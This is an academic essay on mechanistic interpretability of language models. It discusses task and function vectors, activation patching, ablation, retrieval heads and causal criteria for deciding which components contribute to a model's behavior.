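Replacing "hot" with "big" moves us down a column, while replacing the examples moves us to the other column, where every item has a different answer. Changing the examples therefore looks much more like changing a behavior than swapping "John" for "Alex" did, but the French examples are also just the first part of a longer prompt.

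### Where the system ends

Let F(C, x) be the model's answer to item x after context C, the instruction or examples that come before it. If the system is the model together with its context, a researcher who changes C replaces one mapping from items to answers with another. This seems to meet Baumgartner and Casini's requirement that the same inputs lead to different outputs, since "hot" led to "cold" before the change and leads to "chaud" after it. If the system is the weights alone, C and x are both inputs, and the researcher has only given the same function F a different input.

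The notation is equally consistent with both answers. We could also fix the item and let the context vary. "Hot" would then define a mapping from tasks to answers, yet few people would say that typing "hot" reconfigures the model.

A pocket calculator gives 1 for the sine of 90 in degree mode and about 0.894 in radian mode. Pressing the mode key doesn't change the wiring, but most people would say it changes how the calculator works rather than adding to the input, presumably because the mode stays the same over many calculations. A model's weights likewise outlast a conversation, while most contexts don't. But a company can put the same instructions in front of every conversation for months and replace the weights in the meantime, so instructions can outlast weights.

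Because positions attend only backward, the model's activity over the examples doesn't depend on the item that follows. Software can therefore save the results that later positions will need, known as the key-value cache, and reuse them for any number of items. Although the weights are inside the machine and the text of the examples comes from outside, the computer combines "hot" with two sets of stored numbers, the weights and the cache. The cache is the same for every item, so the two together define a single mapping from items to answers.

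This argument for counting the context as part of the system depends on word order. In "hot: give the French translation", the cache already holds the item when the instruction arrives, so the argument would count the item as part of the system and the instruction as input. It would be odd if an instruction stopped manipulating the behavior just because it was moved to the end of the prompt.

The question a researcher wants to answer is probably the best basis for deciding whether the examples in a prompt belong to the system or to its input. To explain how a model that has seen antonym examples finds the opposite of a word, a researcher can hold the examples fixed and count them as part of the system. But the researcher has to vary the examples to explain how the model works out the task from them, so in that case they are input. This fits the rule that a mechanistic explanation starts by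 specifying its phenomenon. The same difference in examples between two runs can therefore count as a change in one behavior and as a change in the input to another.

### A context written as a change in weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that a context's effect on a transformer block is equivalent to a certain change in the block's weights. This seems to support the view that a context reconfigures the model. A block is one layer's attention heads followed by its feed-forward part, which begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W.

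Let a be the attention output for the query without the context, and let d be the change that the context makes to it. With the context, the feed-forward part computes W(a + d). We want a matrix M that gives the same result without the context:

(W + M)a = W(a + d), which requires Ma = Wd.

The matrix M = W d aᵀ/‖a‖² meets this requirement. Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is its squared length, which equals aᵀa. Multiplying M by a gives W d (aᵀa)/‖a‖², and the fraction cancels to leave Wd. Therefore, as long as a is not zero:

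W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ/‖a‖²)a

M is a rank-one matrix, so multiplying any vector by it gives a multiple of one fixed vector, here Wd. Dherin and colleagues also prove that M has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that works.

Most transformers also add the attention output to the feed-forward output, so an exact match requires adding d at the end of the block as well. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs with the context matched those with the altered weights to about one millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modeled on Google's Gemma.

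M is built from a and d, which both depend on the query, so M is not evidence that the examples rewire the model. In the invented example below, W leaves every vector unchanged, and the context adds d = (0, 1) for every word. The change for "hot" is a matrix with 0.5 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, while the change for "big" has its 0.5 in the lower right corner.

| Word | a | Correct result, a + d | With the change for "hot" | With both changes added |
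|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| big | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |
| clean | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | (4, 3.5) |

The change for "hot" has no effect on "big" because the two words' attention outputs are at right angles. Adding the two changes gives one matrix that works for both words but fails for "clean". Adding (0, 1) to everything would get all three right, but only because this example uses the same d for every word. In a real model, d also varies because different words attend to the context differently.

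For each query, some set of altered weights would reproduce the effect of the context, but that set may differ from one query to the next. A rewired system would use the same set for all of them. Dherin and colleagues suggest that, in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly, and they stress that the computer never carries out the update.

The derivation also doesn't depend on the task, and it holds for any context, even in an untrained network. Let a be the attention output at the last word of the Alex sentence, and a + d the output at the same place in the John sentence. By the same algebra, swapping the names is also a rank-one change in weights. If such a change were enough to count as a change in behavior, every prompt contrast would count, and we would lose the distinction between changing the item and changing the task.

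In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a single fixed weight change can reproduce the effect of an instruction. They ran the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on sample items with and without the instruction. Layer by layer, they fitted the one weight change that best made up for the missing instruction across all the samples, then tested the altered model without the instruction.

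| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with altered weights and no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a few numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

For arithmetic, the instruction and the weight change gave the same answer to every test item, so it is hard to insist that only the weight change altered how the model responds to numbers. Someone who counts only weight changes can still reply that the altered model multiplies without any instruction and the original doesn't, so their full tables differ. The result for capitals is much worse. A better method of fitting the weights might narrow the gap, but it is not yet clear that one weight change could replace that instruction. Mazzawi and colleagues also fitted invented dictionaries into the weights, and accuracy dropped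 significantly when they worded the questions differently from those used in the fitting.

### Vectors that carry a task

The distinction between context and item would be less arbitrary if the model handled the two separately. In 2023, two groups found evidence that it does, at least roughly.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a set of examples followed by a dummy item, such as "Plum →". They saved the model's internal state at the arrow, partway through the layers, and called it a task vector. They then ran the model on a new item with no examples and replaced the state at the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks, models run this way kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they reached with examples, while models with neither examples nor a task vector reached only 10 to 20 percent.

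Hendel and colleagues also put the examples and the task vector in conflict. When the examples asked for the next letter of the alphabet, such as "b" for "a", LLaMA models answered correctly 92 percent of the time. When the researchers kept those examples but inserted the task vector for capitalizing letters, the models correctly capitalized the letter 77 percent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then patched the average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They picked the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task. The table gives average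 accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms and English to French, on items the model got right when given ten correct examples.

| Model | Examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) with function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the opposite of the word, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7 percent of the time.

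These results make the task look like a setting inside the model. If the behavior in Craver's test is a capacity, there is a problem, because a mapping from items to answers doesn't determine what any head does on a given run. The results help with this, since the task seems to determine much of the output of the heads that carry a function vector, whatever the item is. A researcher could treat "which task the model is doing" as a variable, set it by changing the examples, and record those heads. This would still not be an ideal intervention on the behavior, because the examples affect the heads directly.

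Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and synonym, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles across the two formats. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym examples with English-French ones and ended with "salty →". The model favored French and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 percent. Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised that probability by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector from French prompts instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made an opening bracket more likely. The examples evidently set the language and layout of the answer as well as the task of finding the opposite.

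Opiełka and colleagues found heads whose output depended more on the relation than on the format. But in each of the four models they tested, at most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 heads that drove the answers.

Instructions and examples also work partly through different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared only seven heads in the Llama models with three billion parameters, and only four in those with eight billion. This difference is unsurprising if the context is part of the system, because these are then two systems that give similar answers. If the system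 is the weights alone, it has two partly separate ways of naming capitals, and a researcher who used only examples would miss much of the mechanism.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the task is readable almost throughout the context once the model has seen a full example, but that a state which can carry the task to another prompt often forms only at the token just before the answer, after the item has arrived. This fits poorly with the idea that a model is set up for a task and then waits for an item. It does not rule the idea out, because states from before the item could partly restore the task.

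A task vector may be closer to an input than to a setting. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that an inserted vector acts like one extra example, blended from the examples in the original prompt. They predicted that it would fail on certain one-to-one mappings that a single example cannot convey, and confirmed this in working language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. This suggests that the vectors select among mappings the weights already provide. Someone who counts only the weights would describe the effect of any prompt in the same way.

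Changing the task also tends to change the answer, which makes a task contrast harder to interpret. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) distinguishes heads whose output can be read as the name of the task, such as "capital city", from those whose output can be read as the answer, such as "Tokyo". Going from "hot → cold" to "hot → chaud" should change both kinds. An item with the same answer under both tasks can help separate them. After examples of capitals or of largest cities, the answer for "France" is "Paris" either way, but for "Turkey" it is "Ankara" or "Istanbul". A researcher who tested only France could see the task heads change without any change in behavior on that item, even though the mapping from countries to cities had changed.

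### Thinking about aquariums

An experiment at Anthropic went further and kept the whole written response the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), the researchers asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the control condition, they told the model not to think about the word.

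To measure the effect, they made a vector for "aquariums" by recording the model's activity in response to that word and subtracting its average activity for many other words. They then checked how closely the activity at each token of the written sentence matched the direction of this vector, using vectors for unrelated words as a baseline.

All the models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it less strongly, though most still represented it somewhat. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as asking directly. Phrases that only mentioned the word, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and its positive counterpart, produced a much smaller difference or none in Claude Opus 4.1. So the effect seems to depend on the instruction and not just on whether the word appears in a positive or negative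 phrase.

In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to baseline by the final layer, but in the older Claude 3 models it was still above baseline at that layer. The researchers conclude that it had effectively no influence on what Opus 4.1 wrote. It might still have shifted some probabilities without changing any words.

If the behavior is writing the sentence, the instruction did not change it, and the difference in activity is another effect of the prompt. Craver and colleagues hold that a component must help cause the output, so activity that has no influence on the words is not part of the mechanism for writing them, however reliably it changes with the prompt. Someone who thinks that a context reconfigures the system would have to add that it can do so without changing the mapping, since the same sentence goes in and comes out under both instructions.

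The behavior could also be defined as thinking about aquariums while writing. On Craver's broad view, the instruction then manipulates the behavior by supplying the conditions that set it off, even though the written sentence stays the same. But the recorded activity is the only evidence that the behavior occurred, so the same recording would have to establish both that it occurred and that a part responded.

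This problem would not arise if the behavior ran from the instruction to the model's report of what it was thinking about, because the output would then be the report and not the activity under test. In another part of the study, the researchers inserted a word's vector into a model's activity while it read an unrelated sentence, then asked the model what word it was thinking about. The models could often name the inserted word or a related one, and could still copy the sentence correctly when asked. Someone could ask a model the same question after telling it to think about aquariums, with the instruction hidden from the part of the model that answers.

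## Components that respond and components that contribute

In the aquarium experiment, an instruction changed a model's internal activity without changing the sentence it wrote. Comparing activity across prompts identifies the components that respond to a change in the prompt, but a mechanism consists of the components that contribute to the output. Several groups have recorded a model's activity and then intervened on it to see how far these two sets of components overlap.

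### How much change counts as a response

When a researcher replaces the second "John" with "Alex", activity at the earlier positions stays exactly the same. From the changed name onward, the activity of nearly every head and neuron changes at least slightly, because each one takes in a running total that the name has affected. The network is deterministic, so none of these differences is noise. Almost all 144 heads in GPT-2 small therefore respond to the name.

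Researchers need a threshold to make the claim informative, and statistical significance is a poor one. Suppose a unit's average activity on two sets of prompts differs by a tenth of a standard deviation. The t-statistic, which divides the difference by its expected sampling error, is about 1.1 with 240 prompts in each set and about 11 with 24,000. The larger sample makes us more confident that the unit responds, even though the response is equally small in both cases.

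Another option is to rank the units and keep, say, the top 1 percent. This selects units even in a model where none is specialized for anything, so the ranking is evidence of specialization only when something else, such as an ablation, distinguishes the top units from the rest.

### Bystanders and brackets

A component can respond to an input without contributing to the behavior. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

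Riding a bicycle depends on its bottom bracket, but pedaling doesn't change the bracket. Pedaling does turn the axle inside it, so an experimenter can record the axle's rotation during pedaling and can also turn it directly to drive the bicycle. Craver and colleagues think every mechanism has parts like the bracket, which top-down experiments miss because the mechanism works only if they stay the same. In a transformer, the weights are the clearest examples of such parts, though a head with a constant output can be one too.

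The invented example below represents each head's output as a single number. Before any intervention, the logit difference on the John sentence is 3.0.

| Head | Output on the Alex sentence | Output on the John sentence | John logit difference after zeroing the head | John logit difference after patching in the Alex output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bracket | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
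| Contributor | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

A researcher who only recorded the heads' outputs would rank the bystander first, because its output changes most, while one who only zeroed the heads would rank the bracket head first. Patching identifies the contributor because it tests both whether a head's output changes with the prompt and whether that change affects the model's behavior.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons with attribution patching, a faster approximation, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activity between two prompts by the gradient, which is how much the logit difference changes per unit of activity. The bystander scores 5 × 0 = 0, the bracket 0 × 0.625 = 0, and the contributor 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The approximation assumes that the effect on the logit difference is proportional to the change in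 activity. This holds in the invented example but not always in a real network, so Han and colleagues also ran ablations.

Patching only one direction in a layer's activity is a harder case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that such a patch can change the output through a dormant pathway that has no causal connection to the behavior under study, as Quirke (2026) recounts in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*.

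An example with two numbers shows how this could happen. Let *p* be 1 on the John sentence and −1 on the Alex sentence, and suppose no later layer uses it. Let *q* be 0 on both sentences, and suppose later layers add 2*q* to the logit difference. Patching both numbers from the John run into the Alex run changes (*p*, *q*) from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

Suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, along which *p* and *q* rise together. The sum *p* + *q* is 1 on the John sentence and −1 on the Alex sentence, so the patch raises it by 2 by adding 1 to each number. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1) and raises the logit difference by 2. The diagonal seems to both respond and contribute, although *p* only responds and *q* affects the logit difference only when someone alters it.

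The pathway through *q* can't help explain the answer to the John sentence, because *q* was 0 on that run. It may still be a real feature of the network, and some other prompt might use it.

### Heads that copy from a long text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question it could answer only from that sentence. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

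Wu and colleagues counted a head as copying a token if the head attended most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence while the model was writing it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 tokens out of 10 scores 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

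Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads passed this threshold. Between 45 and 73 percent scored zero, although their activity must also have changed with the text.

The score counts a token only if the model writes it, but a head that attends to "sandwich" while the model writes "sandwich" may not have caused the model to write it. To test this, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads, tested the models on a new set of hidden sentences, and compared the results with those from masking the same number of random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's test score to below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently but gave wrong answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers masked only some of the retrieval heads, a model might mention the sandwich and leave out the park.

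Masking retrieval heads also made little difference when a model answered questions from memory without writing out its reasoning. This is good evidence that the network doesn't need these heads for all text. But the evidence is about the heads as a group, and a head that scored 0.12 could belong to the group without contributing anything. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses essentially the same score to detect retrieval heads.

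### Units that prefer sentences to non-words

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) took the contrast in *The LLM Language Network* directly from brain imaging. They gave models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their units were the individual numbers in the running total after each layer. Llama 3 8B has 131,072 of these (32 layers × 4,096 numbers). They ranked the units by the t-statistic for sentences versus non-words, then ablated the most language-selective units and, for comparison, random units from the rest.

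In ten models, ablating the top 0.125 percent of units, about 164 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, lowered performance on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations. Ablating random units had an effect size of 0.1. After the researchers ablated the top 1 percent in Mistral 7B, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool". It finished the sentence normally when they ablated random units instead.

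These units clearly respond and contribute, but what they respond and contribute to is less clear. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input, and so fails at any task given in words. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used narrower contrasts to find the units most responsive to each of 67 features of English syntax in seven models. These units also supported the models' performance.

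The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic and found specialized units for reasoning in only three of ten models. They also contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs, and found specialized units for thinking about other minds in only four.

The larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, had more discouraging results. Zeroing the 1 percent of units that a contrast ranked highest did not reduce performance significantly more than zeroing random units. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, zeroing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than zeroing the most active ones. Units from the arithmetic contrast even mattered more for false-belief questions than units from the false-belief contrast.

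The false-belief contrast used only ten stories of each kind, so the selected units may have responded to some incidental feature of the stories. Large negative values may explain the result for the least active units. If "least active" includes units with such values, setting them to zero is a big change, and later layers may rely on those values.

Han and colleagues had more success with 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used pairs of prompts that differed slightly but had different correct answers. They used attribution patching to select the top 0.1 percent of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the other prompt in each pair. Across six models, this lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. For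 social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 percent.

The two studies used different models, tasks and units, so we can't attribute the better result to one choice. But Han and colleagues selected neurons partly by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas the follow-up selected units only by their activity. This difference in selection seems likely to explain part of the difference in results. A researcher could test this by ranking the neurons in Han and colleagues' models by activity alone and repeating the ablations.

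### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that account for most of the model's performance on the John and Mary task. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". These later heads, called name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

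The name movers respond unusually clearly, putting an average of 59 percent of their attention on the right name. To test whether these heads would copy any name they attended to, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would add to the logits if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

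"Interpretability in the Wild" introduced path patching to measure what a head contributes directly. The method changes the head's output only along routes to the logits that don't pass through other attention heads. The replacement activity came from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching three name movers caused the largest drops in the logit difference, while patching two other heads, called negative name movers, caused large increases. These two heads also respond to the names, but they reduce the model's preference for the right answer, which may keep it from being too confident when it is wrong.

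Wang and colleagues also found backup name movers, which don't normally copy the name but start doing so when a researcher ablates the regular name movers. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 and a name mover contributes 2.0 of it. If the researcher ablates this head and the backups add 1.5, the difference falls only to 2.5, so the head appears to contribute 0.5. If the researcher also holds the backups at their original activity, the difference falls by the full 2.0, to 1.0. Path patching avoids this problem because the change in the name mover never reaches the backup heads.

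The kidneys in Craver and colleagues' example differ slightly from the backup heads, because both kidneys work all the time. The backup heads don't do the copying on an undamaged run, so they aren't part of the mechanism that produced "Mary" on that run. They do help explain how the model can still answer after damage, and Wang and colleagues include them among the 26 heads.

Hu and colleagues point out that the amount of repair after an ablation varies by input. They describe an experiment on the motor cortex of mice that distinguishes a redundant part from an irrelevant one. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity patterns soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the patterns did not recover before the mouse had to move. A researcher could similarly ablate a name mover alone, its backups alone, and then both together.

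Recordings from this task also need to be sorted by whether the model got the prompt right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7 percent of its prompts right. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3 percent, but they only required the model to rank the right name above the wrong one. At the lower rate, about a fifth of the recordings would come from failed runs, which CR2\* excludes.

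### The same kind of activity, in the same range

A part can pass the recording test because of one thing it does and the ablation test because of another. Craver and colleagues added the matching condition to exclude such cases.

Suppose touching the worm's head makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while in another experiment, driving the same neuron at a steady 80 impulses per second makes the worm turn. A report could describe the neuron as "activated" in both experiments, although the activity was different in kind. The activity can also differ in degree. Brushing the worm's head makes its ALML neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron. But no amount of brushing with a hair will kill it, so the touch doesn't cause the neuron's death by making it fire faster.

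The same care applies to attention heads. A head in GPT-2 small adds a list of 768 numbers to the running total, and two lists of the same overall size can affect later layers quite differently.

Patching usually meets the matching condition, but zeroing often doesn't. For example, the bracket in the first table has an output of 4 on both sentences, so zeroing it sets the output to a value the researcher never recorded. If a head's output is close to zero on the control prompt, zeroing and patching have nearly the same effect. Han and colleagues got similar results from patching, zeroing and averaging, so the choice doesn't always matter.

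Averages depend on the prompts that go into them. An average over John sentences would keep the information that one name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names. They also averaged each sentence template separately to keep a head's information about grammar. This kind of ablation already contains a prompt contrast, because its effect depends on how the John sentences differ from the sentences in the average.

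Patching one direction within a layer can match the value along that direction and still leave the layer in a state that neither sentence produces. The diagonal patch set *p* + *q* to exactly its value on the John sentence, but *q* was then 1, a value it has on neither sentence. Patching the layer's whole activity would have avoided this.

### Tests passed under different conditions

Even with matching, a part can pass all the tests without carrying any influence from the input to the output. Baumgartner and Casini show this with an abstract system in which the tests take place under different background conditions.

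Their system translates into a simplified transformer with two heads, F and G, each either on or off. G is on whenever a name is repeated. The model either prefers "Mary" or doesn't. The background is everything else that could affect the heads, such as the other words in the sentence, and it comes in three versions.

| Background | When F is on | When the model prefers "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | When F and G are both on |
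| 2 | Never, unless a researcher turns it on | When F is on |
| 3 | When a name is repeated | When G is on |

Now suppose that a researcher tests F in three experiments:

- **Inhibition (CR1i), in background 1:** with a repeated name, both heads are on and the model prefers "Mary". Turning F off removes the preference.
- **Stimulation (CR1e), in background 2:** turning F on produces the preference.
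- **Recording (CR2\*), in background 3:** with a repeated name, the model prefers "Mary" and F is on.

F passes every test, and "on" means the same thing in all three, so the matching condition holds. But the name affects F only in background 3, and F affects the preference only in backgrounds 1 and 2, so the name doesn't influence the answer through F in any background.

The problem shows up when the researcher runs all the tests in one background. In background 3, the model still prefers "Mary" when the researcher repeats the name and turns F off, because G is on. In background 1, F passes the inhibition test, but comparing a repeated name with an unrepeated one shows that F is on in both cases. In background 2, F is off in both cases.

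Baumgartner and Casini point to a standard test that also deals with the second path. The researcher keeps the background the same, holds G at its value for the original name, and changes the name. If the preference changes, the influence must have come through F, but in this system the preference never changes. If the researcher instead holds F fixed in background 3 and lets G respond, the preference changes with the name, so head G carries the influence.

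Activation patching does much the same thing in one step. The researcher runs the model on a sentence without a repeated name and inserts F's activity from a sentence that repeats a name but is otherwise identical. G keeps the value it has without the repetition. In backgrounds 1 and 2, the inserted activity matches the activity it replaces, so the patch changes nothing. In background 3, the patch turns F on but does not affect the preference. The indirect effect is zero in all three backgrounds.

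This is easier to do in a transformer than in an animal, since a researcher can keep the weights and every other word the same. But researchers often record on one set of prompts and ablate on another. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units with sentences and non-words, then tested them on separate language benchmarks. The follow-up selected units with short stories about beliefs and photographs, then tested them on benchmarks with longer stories and dialogues. Testing on new material helps show whether a finding generalizes, but it doesn't show that the response seen in the first set affects the answers in the second.

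### Moving a computation to another prompt

A head can also pass several tests on one prompt without carrying anything that a researcher could use on another. Quirke tested attention heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using five families of simple tasks: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The heads had to pass three fairly standard checks:

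- **Necessity:** zeroing the heads damages one family of tasks more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the heads' activity.
- **Repair:** after zeroing a head, restoring its original activity on the same prompt undoes most of the damage.

In the repair check, Quirke restored a head's activity either only over the prompt or only over the answer, which shows when the model needs the head. The check is otherwise weak evidence, because restoring all of the activity would undo the ablation completely.

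Quirke then copied heads' activity from a prompt that asked for one operation to a similar prompt that asked for another. If a head carries the instruction to add, its activity from an addition prompt should shift the model's answer to a subtraction prompt toward the sum.

For clock times, zeroing the five selected heads in the model Qwen typically divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other families. Restoring the leading head over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage from zeroing it, while restoring it over the answer repaired 6 percent. When Quirke moved this head's activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the probability of the addition answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. The corresponding increase was a factor of about 3.8 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the patch evidently moved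 something general about the prompt rather than addition.

Eight of the heads and groups of heads that Quirke presents as representative passed the repair check over the prompt, but none of the eight transferred an operation cleanly. Some patches had almost no effect, some pushed in the wrong direction, and some did no better than a control.

The models may still have transferable state for these operations. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, and mostly on attention heads. The same kind of intervention with a function vector raised success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but failed completely when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors did override conflicting examples, but that intervention replaced a model's entire state at one position, whereas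 Quirke replaced the output of selected heads.

A head can also belong to a mechanism even if its effect doesn't transfer to a new prompt. By Craver's criterion, a part belongs to a mechanism if it contributes to the behavior under the relevant conditions, and a head might contribute only in combination with other heads that the new prompt doesn't activate. A failed transfer is therefore a reason to doubt that the head encodes addition, but not a reason to doubt that it helps the model add on the original prompt.

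In their proposal for stricter inference, Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that the behavior depends on a component. To establish what the component does, they recommend stating the operation it is supposed to perform, then predicting what an intervention should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. They also want researchers to treat the choice to study heads, neurons or larger patterns as a hypothesis, since one neuron's response may be a small part of activity spread over many.

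Wang and colleagues' account of the John and Mary task is specific enough to give such predictions. If S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John", disrupting the S-inhibition heads should make the name movers attend to "John" more but not stop them from copying whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues compared the name movers' attention before and after a patch of this kind.

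Comparing two prompts can test a prediction about what information a head passes on. Wang and colleagues think that the heads that detect the repetition pass on the position of the earlier "John", not the name itself. Changing "John and Mary" to "Mary and John" at the start of the sentence changes that position but keeps the repeated name and the right answer the same. If they are right, the output of these heads should change with the position. Recording those outputs can test this, but showing that later heads use the position would still require patching.

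## What else differs between two prompts

Replacing the second "John" with "Alex" removes the repeated name. It also removes one mention of John, raises the number of people from two to three, and makes it unclear who received the drink. A head whose activity changes with the name could be responding to any of these differences.

This fat-handedness differs from the kind that arises because parts belong to wholes. Changing the preference for "Mary" always changes the output of at least one head, whatever prompts the researcher chooses, but the third person appears only because the researcher chose "Alex". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" also changes the preference, without adding a person to the sentence. A side effect is avoidable if some other pair of prompts can change the behavior without it.

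Avoidable differences can mislead a researcher about what a component does and even about whether it belongs to the mechanism. On Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory, repeated failure to change a behavior without changing certain components is evidence that those components are part of its mechanism. Suppose every control sentence a researcher tries mentions a third person. A head that only tracks the number of people would then change whenever the preference did, but only because the range of prompts was so narrow.

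### Changing a text to change a property

Social scientists who study how texts affect readers have the same problem. A campaign can't make an advertisement more negative without changing its words, and the new words may differ from the old ones in other ways that affect voters. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a property like negativity a latent treatment, because researchers can change it only by changing the text.

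Let Z be the property of interest and B everything else in the text that affects the reader's response. Even if chance decides who reads which text, comparing the average responses gives the effect of Z only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Independence:** the other features are distributed in the same way among texts with the property and texts without it.
- **Irrelevance:** the other features do not affect the average response.

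In one of Fong and Grimmer's invented examples, negative advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points, but a simple comparison gives a drop of 10.7 points because the non-negative advertisements discuss policy more often, and policy advertisements are associated with higher turnout.

In a prompt contrast, the response is a component's activity. Researchers can run the same model on both prompts, which rules out differences between readers. But a single pair of prompts can't meet the independence condition, because every other difference between the two texts coincides perfectly with the property. The researcher has to assume that the component doesn't respond to those other differences. Since nearly every head responds at least slightly to any changed word, the researcher can reasonably assume only that the other effects are small.

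Fong and Grimmer reviewed articles from two political science journals, including 29 survey experiments. In 66 percent of the experiments, another property of the text may have varied along with the one under study, and 97 percent used only one text per condition. They see one advantage in working with text, because every possible confounder is in the text itself and researchers can measure any they think of.

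Measuring the other features and adjusting for them works less well when particular words define the property. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) give the example of product reviews that contain "loved" or "hated". A detailed numerical summary of a review will record which word it contains, so no positive review has a negative counterpart with a similar summary. They prove a limit on how many usable comparisons remain. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in guessing the property from the summary. Then at most a fraction R/α of the texts have a chance between α and 1 − α of having the property, given the summary. If R is 1 percent and α is 0.1, at most 10 percent of the texts fall in that range. They propose hiding the defining words while building the summary.

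Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, asked people to write political arguments, then asked others to edit each one to express more or less humility while keeping everything else the same. This avoided the need for statistical adjustment. Across 1,830 texts and 6,994 ratings, humble wording made arguments seem less aggressive, but potentially also less informative and persuasive. When they used this material to test methods of statistical adjustment, those based on language models did worse than those that used only which words a text contained.

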